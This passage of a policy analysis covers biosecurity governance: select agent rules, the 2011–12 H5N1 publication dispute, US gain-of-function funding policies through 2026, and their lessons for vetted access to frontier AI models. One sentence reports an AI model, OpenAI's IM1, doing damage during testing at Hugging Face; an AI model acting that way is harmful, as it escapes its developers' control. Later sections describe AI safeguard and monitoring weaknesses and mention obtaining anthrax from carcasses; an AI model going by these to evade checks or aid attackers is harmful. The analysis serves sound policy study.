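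There is less evidence that the rules have stopped anyone since. Morse's assessment of the rules gives no example of an outsider whose planned attack they prevented. Most of the people the FBI rejects are not outsiders in the relevant sense, because a laboratory has already chosen them for a job. The Select Agent Program referred 14 matters to the FBI for possible investigation in 2024, but a referral is not evidence of a planned attack.

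None of the 727 reports from 2004 to 2010 described a theft, and laboratories reported no thefts in 2024. This is fairly good evidence that outsiders were not breaking in, because a burglary usually leaves signs, but it is poor evidence about insiders, who could remove a trace of bacteria without anyone noticing.

Outsiders who cannot get a select agent from a laboratory may have other sources. Anthrax regularly kills livestock in North America, and someone with microbiological training could recover the bacterium from a carcass. The federal working group noted in 2009 that scientists could already build some of the listed viruses from scratch. An attacker can also choose an organism that the rules do not cover. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* warns that focusing on a short list can lead governments to neglect other dangerous microbes.

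The working group's examples of biological crimes in the United States illustrate both problems. In 1984 a religious cult in Oregon infected 751 people by putting *Salmonella* in restaurant salad bars. In 1996 a laboratory technician in Texas made 12 people ill with *Shigella* from a hospital's collection. The third example is the anthrax letters. Neither *Salmonella* nor *Shigella* appears on the select agent list that Morse gives. Two of the three attacks seem to have come from people with legitimate access to the organism, and two used organisms that the list would not have restricted. Three cases are too few for a general estimate, but they give little reason to think that access to listed agents was the main obstacle for attackers.

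Attackers also need to grow the organism in quantity, keep it alive and spread it effectively. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax near Tokyo in 1993 and failed to cause an outbreak. Many attackers would fail even with a live culture, so the rarity of biological attacks is weak evidence that the access rules work.

Casadevall and Relman criticized the rules but thought they could make an important contribution for smallpox, which no longer exists in nature, and for Ebola, which is hard to find there. For anthrax and plague, the rules are more likely to stop someone like Harris, who could order a vial by post, than a skilled microbiologist prepared to collect the bacteria from an infected animal.

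## Withholding published results: the bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The select agent rules govern who may hold a dangerous pathogen, but not what those people may publish about it. In 2011, two laboratories working under the rules altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals scientists most often use to study how flu spreads in people. The NSABB, the US government's biosecurity advisory board, recommended that the journals publish the results without key details, but reversed its recommendation about three months later.

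H5N1 was alarming because it killed most of the people known to have caught it. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* (Swazo, 2013) reports 577 confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. The true death rate may have been much lower, because people with mild infections rarely get tested, but experts disagreed about this. The virus was not known to keep spreading from person to person.

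### From a conference in Malta to publication

Ron Fouchier, the Rotterdam virologist who later called the risk of such work negligible, announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led the other group. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who was a member of the NSABB, recounts in *H5N1* that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns, and that the health department then asked the board for advice.

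In December, all 23 members of the NSABB voted to recommend that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had never recommended such cuts before, and it could not enforce them. In 2005, the health department had asked a journal not to publish the paper on botulinum toxin in the milk supply, and the journal published it anyway. This time the editors and scientists agreed. But *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that *Science* wanted the government to produce a "written, transparent plan" for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

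In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments that would make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They wanted time to explain the work and to let governments discuss it. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that they extended the pause and ended it after a year. The pause removed about a year of accident risk from new experiments, but the altered viruses stayed in the two laboratories and the research then resumed. Any lasting reduction in risk had to come from the funding rules that the US government drew up during the pause.

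In February, the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 experts to Geneva, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and editors from both journals. The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) reprints their conclusions. The group preferred full publication, after a delay to explain the research to the public and review its safety. They agreed that redaction, or publishing without the sensitive details, was "not viable" because public health agencies needed the information urgently. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that two participants did not support full publication: Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had paid for the studies.

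The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some further changes. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains the reversal. The majority had concluded that the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near future. Fouchier had clarified that his altered virus was less deadly than many people had assumed. None of the seven ferrets that caught it through the air died. The majority also thought the data could improve surveillance, and that withholding them could damage cooperation with countries where the virus was circulating. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse.

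### Why partial publication failed

Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, gave a more practical reason for the reversal. He told Holtcamp that there wasn't "a good international mechanism" for passing the details to those who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

According to the NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), after the December vote the government began looking for a secure way to share the details. In March, officials told the board they had not found one. In November, the only choices were still to publish openly or to restrict the information severely, for instance by classifying it.

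Someone would have had to decide which scientists could see the details. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that no authority was both able and willing to do so, since one laboratory was in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international. The US government could not have solved the problem by classifying the papers because, as the biologist Ron Atlas pointed out to Holtcamp, it can classify only American research.

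If the details were useful for spotting dangerous strains, public health laboratories in every country with infected birds had a good claim to see them. The details would probably have leaked if shared that widely, but restricting them to a much smaller group would have excluded many of the people the scheme was meant to help.

A working scheme might not have changed the March vote, because the majority also thought the papers were less dangerous than they had first seemed. But both the majority and the dissenters said such a scheme was critically needed, so some members may have voted for full publication only because the alternative was to share nothing.

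Withholding was easier in a 2013 case, when researchers described a new type of botulinum toxin that had no effective treatment. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, reports that they consulted US agencies and then agreed with the journal to leave out the genetic sequence until an antitoxin existed. The researchers themselves wanted to withhold the data, and the delay had a defined end, whereas nobody set a comparable end point for the H5N1 details.

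### The Dutch export licence

Dutch officials had no law for blocking dangerous research, so to control Fouchier's paper they treated sending it to an American journal as an export. An EU regulation from 2009 requires licences for exporting certain pathogens and related technical data, but exempts basic research and information that is already public. CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that Fouchier at first refused to apply for a licence, saying he did not want to "create a precedent". According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he could have faced up to six years in prison. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on April 27, 2012.

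His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to overturn the requirement, but a district court sided with the government in September 2013. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), the court reasoned that making the virus airborne was a practical goal and so went beyond basic research, and that scientists cannot decide for themselves whether the exemption covers their work.

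An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015 on procedural grounds. The court held that Erasmus had no case to bring because it already had its licence, and did not decide whether the government had been entitled to demand one. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, concluded that the legal basis for such demands remained unclear. He told Arms Control Law that scientists generally assumed they still had to apply.

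The export licence delayed the information without keeping it from anyone. The European Society for Virology (ESV 2015) blames the licence for Fouchier's paper appearing seven weeks after Kawaoka's, although the NSABB had also asked Fouchier for changes. He might not have needed a licence to publish in a European journal, which people anywhere could have read online.

### Who needed the details

Scientists who favoured full publication argued that laboratories could look for the dangerous mutations in bird samples and governments could use the data to choose vaccine strains. Kawaoka told *Scientific American*, in "Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies", that the board had come to understand how few further changes the circulating viruses would need.

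Some supporters also stressed that the experiments had disproved a common belief that H5N1 could not adapt to spread between mammals. That was an important discovery, but the redacted papers would have reported it too. Only the arguments about surveillance and vaccines depended on the details.

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the NSABB, thought those arguments were weak. He had voted for publishing Kawaoka's paper but against publishing Fouchier's, and in April he set out his objections in a letter to the NIH that soon leaked. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes the letter. It appeared in CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes. He complained that the board had heard from nobody who worked on the front line of H5N1 surveillance. Experts in that work had told him that, without major new resources, the data would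 not fundamentally change what they did. He also complained that the board had seen no data on whether the mutations would help anyone develop vaccines, and that the experts who judged how easily others could repeat the work were doing similar research themselves.

His argument about surveillance is persuasive. A list of dangerous mutations helps only if laboratories test enough samples quickly enough to find them before the virus spreads. The dissenters on the board added that the virus might evolve differently in nature, in which case the list could distract people from the mutations that mattered. The virologist Vincent Racaniello, who opposed redaction, argued that results in ferrets may not predict what happens in people. If he was right, publication was less dangerous than the board had feared, but also less useful for surveillance.

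Osterholm's more serious charge was that officials had planned the March meeting to produce a vote for publication, which the NIH denied. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, the official responsible said she had sent members a draft agenda beforehand and could find no comments from him. Her reply doesn't settle whether the choice of speakers was balanced.

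### How rarely journals flag a paper

The H5N1 papers were an exception. In 2003, a group of 32 journal editors had agreed to review submissions for security risks and to change or reject them if necessary. Rappert collected figures on what such reviews found, and Holtcamp reports two studies that screened research at earlier stages.

| What reviewers screened | Number screened | Flagged at first |
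|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts sent to journals of the American Society for Microbiology | 16,000 | 3 (0.02%) |
| Biology manuscripts sent to Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 (0.04%) |
| Progress summaries from NIH-funded projects, 2009 | 3,444 | about 100 (2.9%) |
| Research registered with an NIH biosafety committee, 2004–2008 | 734 | about 12 (1.6%) |

Nature Publishing Group rejected none of its 28 flagged manuscripts for security reasons. Rappert concluded that no formal review of civilian research since 2003 had ultimately found that the risks outweighed the benefits.

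The earlier screening flagged a far larger share, but it may not have found more dangerous work, because the screeners were looking specifically for dual-use research and used different criteria from the journals. When they examined the 12 or so registered projects more closely, they found none whose results someone could readily use to harm the public.

Journals may flag so few papers because very little research is dangerous. Rappert suggests several reasons why they might also miss dangerous papers. Reviewers usually judge one paper at a time, and each paper adds only a little to what others have published, so a dangerous line of research may never include a paper that looks alarming. Few scientists know much about how attackers might use their work. Reviewers also tend to take the benefits of research for granted, while the risk depends on what unknown people plan to do.

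Many journals barely checked papers for dual-use risks. In a survey that Holtcamp describes, only 7.7% of the 155 journals that responded had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor seemed to think that "dual use" referred to two methods of peer review. Scientists may do more on their own initiative. In a 2007 survey, nearly one in six said they had changed their research because of worries about bioterrorism. However, only 16% of those contacted completed the survey, and people who worry about bioterrorism were probably more likely to respond.

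### What a publication check can still prevent

By the time the NSABB saw the manuscripts, both laboratories had the altered viruses, and their staff knew how to make them. Redaction could have made it harder for outsiders to copy the work, but it could not have reduced the risk of an accident, a theft or deliberate misuse by staff in Rotterdam or Wisconsin.

Ehrlich argued that officials should have noticed the danger long before anyone wrote a manuscript, because the experiments clearly fell into categories that the National Research Council had listed in 2004 as needing special scrutiny. Nobody had accused Fouchier of breaking a rule, and he had helped advise on a Dutch code of conduct for biosecurity. In March 2012, the US government introduced a policy of checking federally funded projects for such risks at the proposal stage. Epstein concludes that this policy would have caught the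 H5N1 studies.

An earlier check can prevent more, but reviewers have less evidence. Fouchier's success surprised his own team, according to van der Bruggen, who therefore favours reviewing projects throughout rather than only at the start. Reviewers of a finished paper know much more about what the scientists have made, but they face the strongest resistance, because the scientists have done the work and their careers depend on publishing it.

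The same timing problem applies to an AI model that a developer has trained but not released. Outsiders can steal its weights, employees can misuse it, and the model can do damage during testing, as OpenAI's IM1 did at Hugging Face. Withholding the model from the public prevents none of this. It also does not stop other developers from building an equivalent, just as redacting Fouchier's paper would not have stopped a third laboratory from attempting similar experiments.

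But a developer with a finished model has more options than the NSABB had. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests while still helping with most others, whereas cutting the methods from a paper removes what other scientists need to check the result. The developer can also offer vetted access, which is close to the controlled access that nobody could arrange in 2012.

In another respect, checking AI models at release is a weaker safeguard than checking biology papers at publication. Academic scientists gain little from results they never publish, so most of their important work eventually reaches an editor outside the laboratory. A company can profit for months or years from a model that only its own staff use, and a check that applies only at release would not cover that use.

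## Controls attached to research funding

If a funding agency refuses to pay for a dangerous experiment and the scientists drop it, there is nothing to steal, spill or publish. After the dispute over the bird flu papers, the US government came to rely mainly on funding controls. Since 2014 it has paused funding for some pathogen research twice and rewritten the rules three times.

Epstein traces the basic design to a health department framework of February 2013, which covered experiments that would make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Written criteria determined which proposals needed extra review. Officials above the agency that wanted to fund the work then checked those proposals against a list of principles, including that no safer experiment could answer the same question.

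| Rule | Research it covered | Who decided | Projects caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals | Funding agencies | 21 at first, 10 of them later exempted |
| 2017 framework (P3CO) | Work likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen that is both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | A health department review group | 4 in seven years |
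| 2024 policy | Similar, but with a lower threshold and fewer exemptions | The department funding the work | None, because an executive order displaced it |
| 2025 executive order | Work that could make any infectious agent or toxin more dangerous, with serious consequences for society | Funding agencies | About 40 |
| July 2026 policy | Work on any biological agent that could have one of seven outcomes, with serious consequences for society | Funding agencies, advised by one federal review body | The projects paused in 2025 were still waiting in September 2026 |

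### The 2014 pause and P3CO

The White House announced the first pause on October 17, 2014, after the CDC's anthrax accident and two other lapses at government laboratories. In one, staff found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and in the other, staff contaminated a mild bird flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved making a pathogen more dangerous, but they showed that even the best-equipped laboratories could lose control of one.

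The pause applied to every federal agency so that scientists could not move a blocked project from one agency to another. Agency heads could make exceptions for work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office, shows that laboratories did not always lose their grants because of the pause. In two projects, the money went to other work under the same award.

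In December 2017 the health department ended its part of the pause by adopting P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". P3CO exempted surveillance, vaccine production and unmodified pathogens from nature. Other departments never adopted their own review process, so the 2014 pause formally remained in force for them.

The most important of P3CO's eight principles, according to Epstein, was that the pathogen that scientists wanted to make had to be a credible source of a future pandemic. If the pathogen would never arise without the experiment, the research could only protect people from a danger that it had created.

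### Four reviews in seven years

The department reviewed four projects under P3CO. It approved two that the 2014 pause had stopped, after changes meant to raise their benefits and lower their risks. It funded only the less dangerous parts of the third and refused the fourth in 2024.

The department had not announced the first two approvals when news of them came out in January 2019. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) objected that the department had not named the reviewers or released their assessment of the risks and benefits. They wanted it to publish such assessments, including any dissenting views, before it funded an experiment. They argued that ordinary grant reviews can stay confidential because a poor choice mainly means that a better project goes unfunded, whereas a poor choice about these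 experiments could start a pandemic.

Epstein reports that people who had helped write the policy were surprised that it caught so few projects. In a survey by Gillum and colleagues, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals (17%) said that their institution did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Some may have worked at the same institution, and others may have misunderstood the definition. But if most were right, the large majority of this research was not being reviewed.

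One likely reason is that the department saw only what its own agencies referred to it. They had to refer any proposal they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use such a pathogen. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) criticised the policy for not making clear how the department reviewed and approved proposals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, GAO recommended a documented standard for "reasonably anticipated" and more public information about the reviewers and their expertise. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reported that the department had by then reviewed three proposals, all from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

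Even with a clear standard, people can fail to foresee a result. *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification using annotated sequences* (Godbold, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2001 Australian experiment in which scientists added a mouse immune gene to mousepox virus. The altered virus killed 60% of vaccinated mice. The scientists called this a complete surprise, but later critics argued that earlier research had fully predicted it.

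NIH faced a similar problem with a 2014 proposal from EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that wanted to alter bat coronaviruses to assess their pandemic risk. Some of the work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH decided that neither the pause nor P3CO applied, because it did not expect the altered viruses to be more dangerous to people. It did require the Wuhan scientists to stop and report if an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. Some of the altered viruses later proved more virulent in mice engineered to have a human receptor. NIH has said that this project could not have produced the virus that causes Covid-19, because the viruses involved were too genetically different from it.

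DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, refused to fund an EcoHealth proposal similar to work that another federal agency funded. An agency that wants to fund a project has a reason to conclude that the project needs no further review.

### From review to prohibition

In 2022 Congress gave the White House science office the power to set a binding policy for all federally funded research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. In May 2024 the office issued a policy that merged P3CO with the broader rules on dual-use research. It covered pathogens that cause moderate as well as severe disease, and it removed the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. It was still narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's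 rules, gave the policy an A minus in an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but regretted that the public would still not get detailed information about risky projects.

Epstein mainly criticized the 2024 policy for dropping the requirement that a pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. A project's benefits still had to justify its risks, but scientists could now argue that basic knowledge might one day be valuable enough to justify almost any risk.

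The 2024 policy would have taken effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that universities had already prepared to follow the policy. NIH immediately stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. In June it suspended existing projects of this kind in the United States and ended funding for those run by foreign institutions in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight.

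*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. The total is ten times the number P3CO reviewed in seven years. This comparison is better evidence of the new trigger's breadth than of how much danger the pause removed, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it.

The replacement policy came out on July 28, 2026, almost eleven months late. It prohibits federal funding for work on a biological agent that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of the following outcomes, if serious consequences for society could result:

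1. A more harmful agent. This includes "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might not be able to fight.
2. Weaker natural immunity or a less effective vaccine.
3. Resistance to drugs or other treatments, or an ability to evade detection.
4. Greater stability, transmissibility or ease of spread.
5. A change in which species or tissues the agent infects.
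6. A human, animal or plant population that is more susceptible to it.
7. The return of an eradicated or extinct agent.

This list is nearly the same as the one in the 2012 dual-use policy, which Godbold and colleagues reproduce. But the 2012 list applied to only 15 pathogens and toxins, while the new policy covers any microbe or toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage materials. Under the 2012 policy, a match led to a review rather than a ban. That policy also exempted work that weakened immunity or a vaccine if it had a clinical or agricultural justification.

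### How the July 2026 policy works

The U.S. government policy separates prohibited research from "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could have one of the seven outcomes but which agencies may still fund after a review. A proposal goes through these steps:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the project falls into either category and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the scientist and a review body at the institution make an initial assessment of risks and benefits. The body needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. A designated official at the institution certifies the application.
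3. The funding agency checks the attestation. If it is considering paying for a potentially dangerous project, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to keep the experiments from becoming prohibited research.
4. A single independent federal body reviews these documents and makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days. For declared emergencies and urgent national security work, the target is 30 days.
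5. If the project gets funding, the institution checks it at least once a year. A scientist whose work may have crossed the line must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

Violators can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The federal body may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations (statements that a project raises no concern) each year. This addresses a major weakness of P3CO, since reviewers can now look at proposals that nobody referred to them. But the policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit very few. Even at the full 25%, a single false statement has a 75% chance of going unaudited that year, and three have a 42% chance of all going unaudited. Auditors would also have to recognise a false statement, which takes foresight that scientists and funders have sometimes lacked.

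How strict the policy is depends on what officials count as a serious consequence for society. The policy gives examples, such as a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system, but no numbers. Under a footnote, officials should also weigh a project's possible contribution to medical treatments against its dangers. A lenient official could use that footnote to approve many projects, while a strict one could block routine microbiology. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch said that possible ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

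The government published the policy, dated July 20, before it had built most of this system. The federal review body was due by October 18 and agencies' guidance by November 17, and institutions have until January 16, 2027 to set up their own review bodies. ASPR's *Research Reviews* says that a federally funded research centre will administer the federal body, with details to follow. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will end only when both the guidance and the review mechanisms are in place. Until then, even projects that might pass the review remain paused.

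### Research beyond the funder's reach

An agency can attach conditions only to its own money. Under the policy, companies and institutes that receive no federal funds for life sciences are "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, and the only stated penalty for refusing is that it may affect their chances of getting federal money later. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research by US organisations would require a new law.

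Universities that do receive federal life-science funding must check all of their life-science research against the definitions, including work paid for by companies or charities, and report potentially dangerous projects to their main federal funder every year. The policy encourages universities to have a plan for stopping such projects when they are privately funded, but does not forbid them.

Epstein suggests that the government might be able to regulate private research without a new law by adding enhanced pandemic pathogens to the select agent list, whose rules apply regardless of who funds the work. But these pathogens do not exist yet, so regulators would have to describe them by their properties instead of by name. A court might find such a description too vague for scientists to know what the law prohibits.

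Private funders can adopt similar checks voluntarily. Godbold and colleagues report that the Wellcome Trust, a large British charity, and two of the UK's public research councils screen proposals for dual-use risks. Their checks cover all life-science research rather than a fixed list of pathogens.

Purely computational work is another gap. A scientist may use federal money to develop software that designs new biological agents, unless the project involves a country, institution or person of concern. The prohibition applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent the software has designed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of federal agencies will monitor the use of AI in biology. Monitoring would give the government information about such tools but no control over who gets them.

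### Whether the work moves elsewhere

If scientists respond to a refusal by taking the project to a private or foreign laboratory, the funding rule moves risk to places with less oversight. The fraction of the original risk that remains is m × r, where m is the share of refused projects that move and r is how many times as dangerous each becomes. If a quarter move and become three times as dangerous, 75% of the risk remains. If they become five times as dangerous, the refusals raise the total risk by 25%.

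The best-known example of dangerous work outside the US funding system is the reconstruction of horsepox, an extinct relative of the smallpox virus. In July 2017 it became widely known that David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta in Canada had built the virus from DNA fragments ordered from a commercial supplier. The work cost about $100,000 and was funded by Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company that hoped to develop a new smallpox vaccine. Horsepox appears to pose little danger to people, but critics feared that the published method would help someone recreate smallpox.

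The case shows that a private company can pay for work of this kind abroad, but it is not an example of displacement. Tonix's support did not depend on a US funder turning the project away, and the pause then in force covered only influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The 2012 dual-use policy would not have covered the project even with federal funding, because horsepox was not one of the 15 listed agents. The 2026 policy would probably bar federal money for it, since the project brought back an extinct virus and the policy counts dangerous information among the possible harms. But the policy could not stop a Canadian university from doing the work with company money.

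There is little evidence that US rules have pushed projects elsewhere. The two projects that the health department approved after the 2014 pause are weak evidence against this, because they came back for federal review in 2018. Projects that moved abroad or to a company would be much harder to count, though, since nobody had to report them. In *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, Lowen, Casadevall and colleagues (2023) warned that other countries would move ahead while American research waited for approval, but they gave no example of a project that had already moved.

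Foreign laboratories could expand their research for reasons unrelated to US rules, so a rise in their output would not settle the question. Better evidence would come from following projects that were refused funding to see whether the scientists abandoned them, redesigned them or found another sponsor.

### The cost to surveillance and vaccines

Lowen and colleagues worried mainly that broad triggers would slow work that protects people from pandemics. They were responding to the proposals that preceded the 2024 policy, but their argument also applies to the 2026 one. Some microbes lose virulence in the laboratory, so scientists pass them through animals to keep them useful for research. A rule against making a pathogen "more virulent" might cover this routine step. Scientists who track a new variant or update the seasonal flu vaccine also have little time to wait for a committee.

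They also doubted that reviewers could predict which experiments would make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent, because scientists understand those properties poorly even in the best-studied microbes. Epstein replies that any check before an experiment has to rely on prediction, since waiting for the result would defeat its purpose. He supported ending the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine research in 2024, because a useful goal does not make a dangerous pathogen safe, and a review lets scientists show the risk is justified.

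His reply is more convincing for a review than for a ban, because a needless referral under P3CO only took up a scientist's time, while a broad reading of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy could end a project. Many experiments on drug resistance involve growing bacteria that survive a drug, which resembles the third outcome on the list. The paused projects suggest that this concern is real. Huxiu reports that they included antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen, as well as the tuberculosis research.

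The policy says it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. But the American Society for Microbiology said in July 2026 that shutting down the categories of research in the policy would impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Nobody has measured how much either pause delayed vaccine or surveillance work. As with the select agent rules, any delay would offset part of the gain in safety.

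Critics and supporters of tighter rules agree on some points. Lowen and colleagues accepted that the same oversight should apply whoever pays for the research, and they wanted most of it to happen before the experiment rather than at publication. They preferred to leave more decisions to university biosafety committees, with clear federal guidance. That would be quicker, but the institutions making the decisions would also benefit from the grants.

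### Why funding rules reach little of frontier AI

The closest equivalent for AI would be a review before a developer trains a model. Research grants give a government little power to impose one, because private investors and the developers' own revenue fund most frontier models. NIH could stop biology work at many universities with a single notice, but no agency has comparable influence over the budgets of Anthropic or OpenAI.

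Grant conditions could still affect academic groups that build specialised biology models with public money. These models may be important for designing pathogens even if they are much smaller than a general-purpose chatbot. The 2026 policy mostly does not cover this work, so the government has chosen not to use its funding power in the part of AI where it is strongest.

Governments also buy AI models and could attach conditions to those purchases. The 2026 biology policy makes compliance a condition of payment in contracts as well as grants. A similar clause could require an AI supplier to assess a model's dangers before training it. A company could avoid the requirement by giving up government business, just as a laboratory can avoid the biology rules by giving up federal money. The condition would therefore work best on companies that depend heavily on government contracts.

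An AI developer also decides for itself whether to pay for a training run, and it expects to profit from the result. That is a stronger conflict of interest than NIH had when it decided which of its own projects to refer for review. A government would usually need a law or the companies' agreement to get outside audits of AI companies or an independent decision before training.

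## Deciding who gets access to a restricted model

Funding rules barely apply to the companies that build frontier models, so those companies mostly decide for themselves who may use a restricted model. In 2012 no agency was willing to choose which scientists could see the withheld details of the bird flu papers. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were regularly making similar choices through vetted access programmes for biology and computer security.

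### From application to revocation

OpenAI launched its biology model GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 for business customers in the United States and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on September 11. An authorised representative applies for each organisation. Laboratories at US universities that have no enterprise agreement with OpenAI can apply through a separate academic plan.

OpenAI's *Request access* requires an organisation to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit. The organisation needs a way to report misconduct, precautions against misuse by its own staff and a named person accountable for safety. It must also limit access to people with an approved need. The person applying shows a government ID and gives basic information about the business.

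Successful applicants get access to one of two tiers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier is for frontier biology, has looser monitoring and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Moving from Discovery to Research requires another review. In both tiers, only the organisation's own staff may use the model, and they may not build it into a product for outsiders.

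Vetting users matters more for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 than for OpenAI's public models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained this version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI also doesn't use the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time. Instead, it looks for misuse with automated classifiers, warning signs in an account's behaviour and, where available, specialist reviewers. If it finds misuse, it can narrow or revoke access, but by then the user may already have the answer.

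OpenAI has a separate programme for biologists who use its mainline models, and publishes the contract in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend them without a refund "in its sole discretion".

Anthropic's scheme for security professionals has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

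| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

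Individuals show a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team access for its own testers must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide evidence of skill, such as security certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It reviews every application for the Specialized tier with the US government.

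Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, but exempt organisations can use the models internally with no data retained. If Anthropic later suspects one of these organisations, it has no stored conversations to review. The company is developing a system that would keep the data on the customer's cloud servers, where the customer's staff would do any human review by default. This would protect trade secrets, but it would be a weaker check if the customer's own security team were responsible for the misuse.

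### One model with two sets of safeguards

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, it gave the security partners in Project Glasswing the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5's classifiers pass risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that they did so in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that the two models performed effectively the same in the rest.

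Anthropic planned to lift safeguards by subject, so its programme for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. This would limit the damage from a mistaken approval, since a dishonest biologist would not also get help with hacking.

Anthropic has since moved the boundary between the two versions. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September that the public could use the new model to find software flaws, but still not to build exploits or run break-in tests. By then anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at building exploits. Continuing to restrict flaw-finding would therefore have withheld little from attackers, while the restriction on exploits still withheld a capability they could not easily get elsewhere.

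### Matching credentials to risk

Most existing programmes approve an organisation once and then give it broad access within a field. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) instead proposes that the credentials a user needs should depend on what the model's response would contain.

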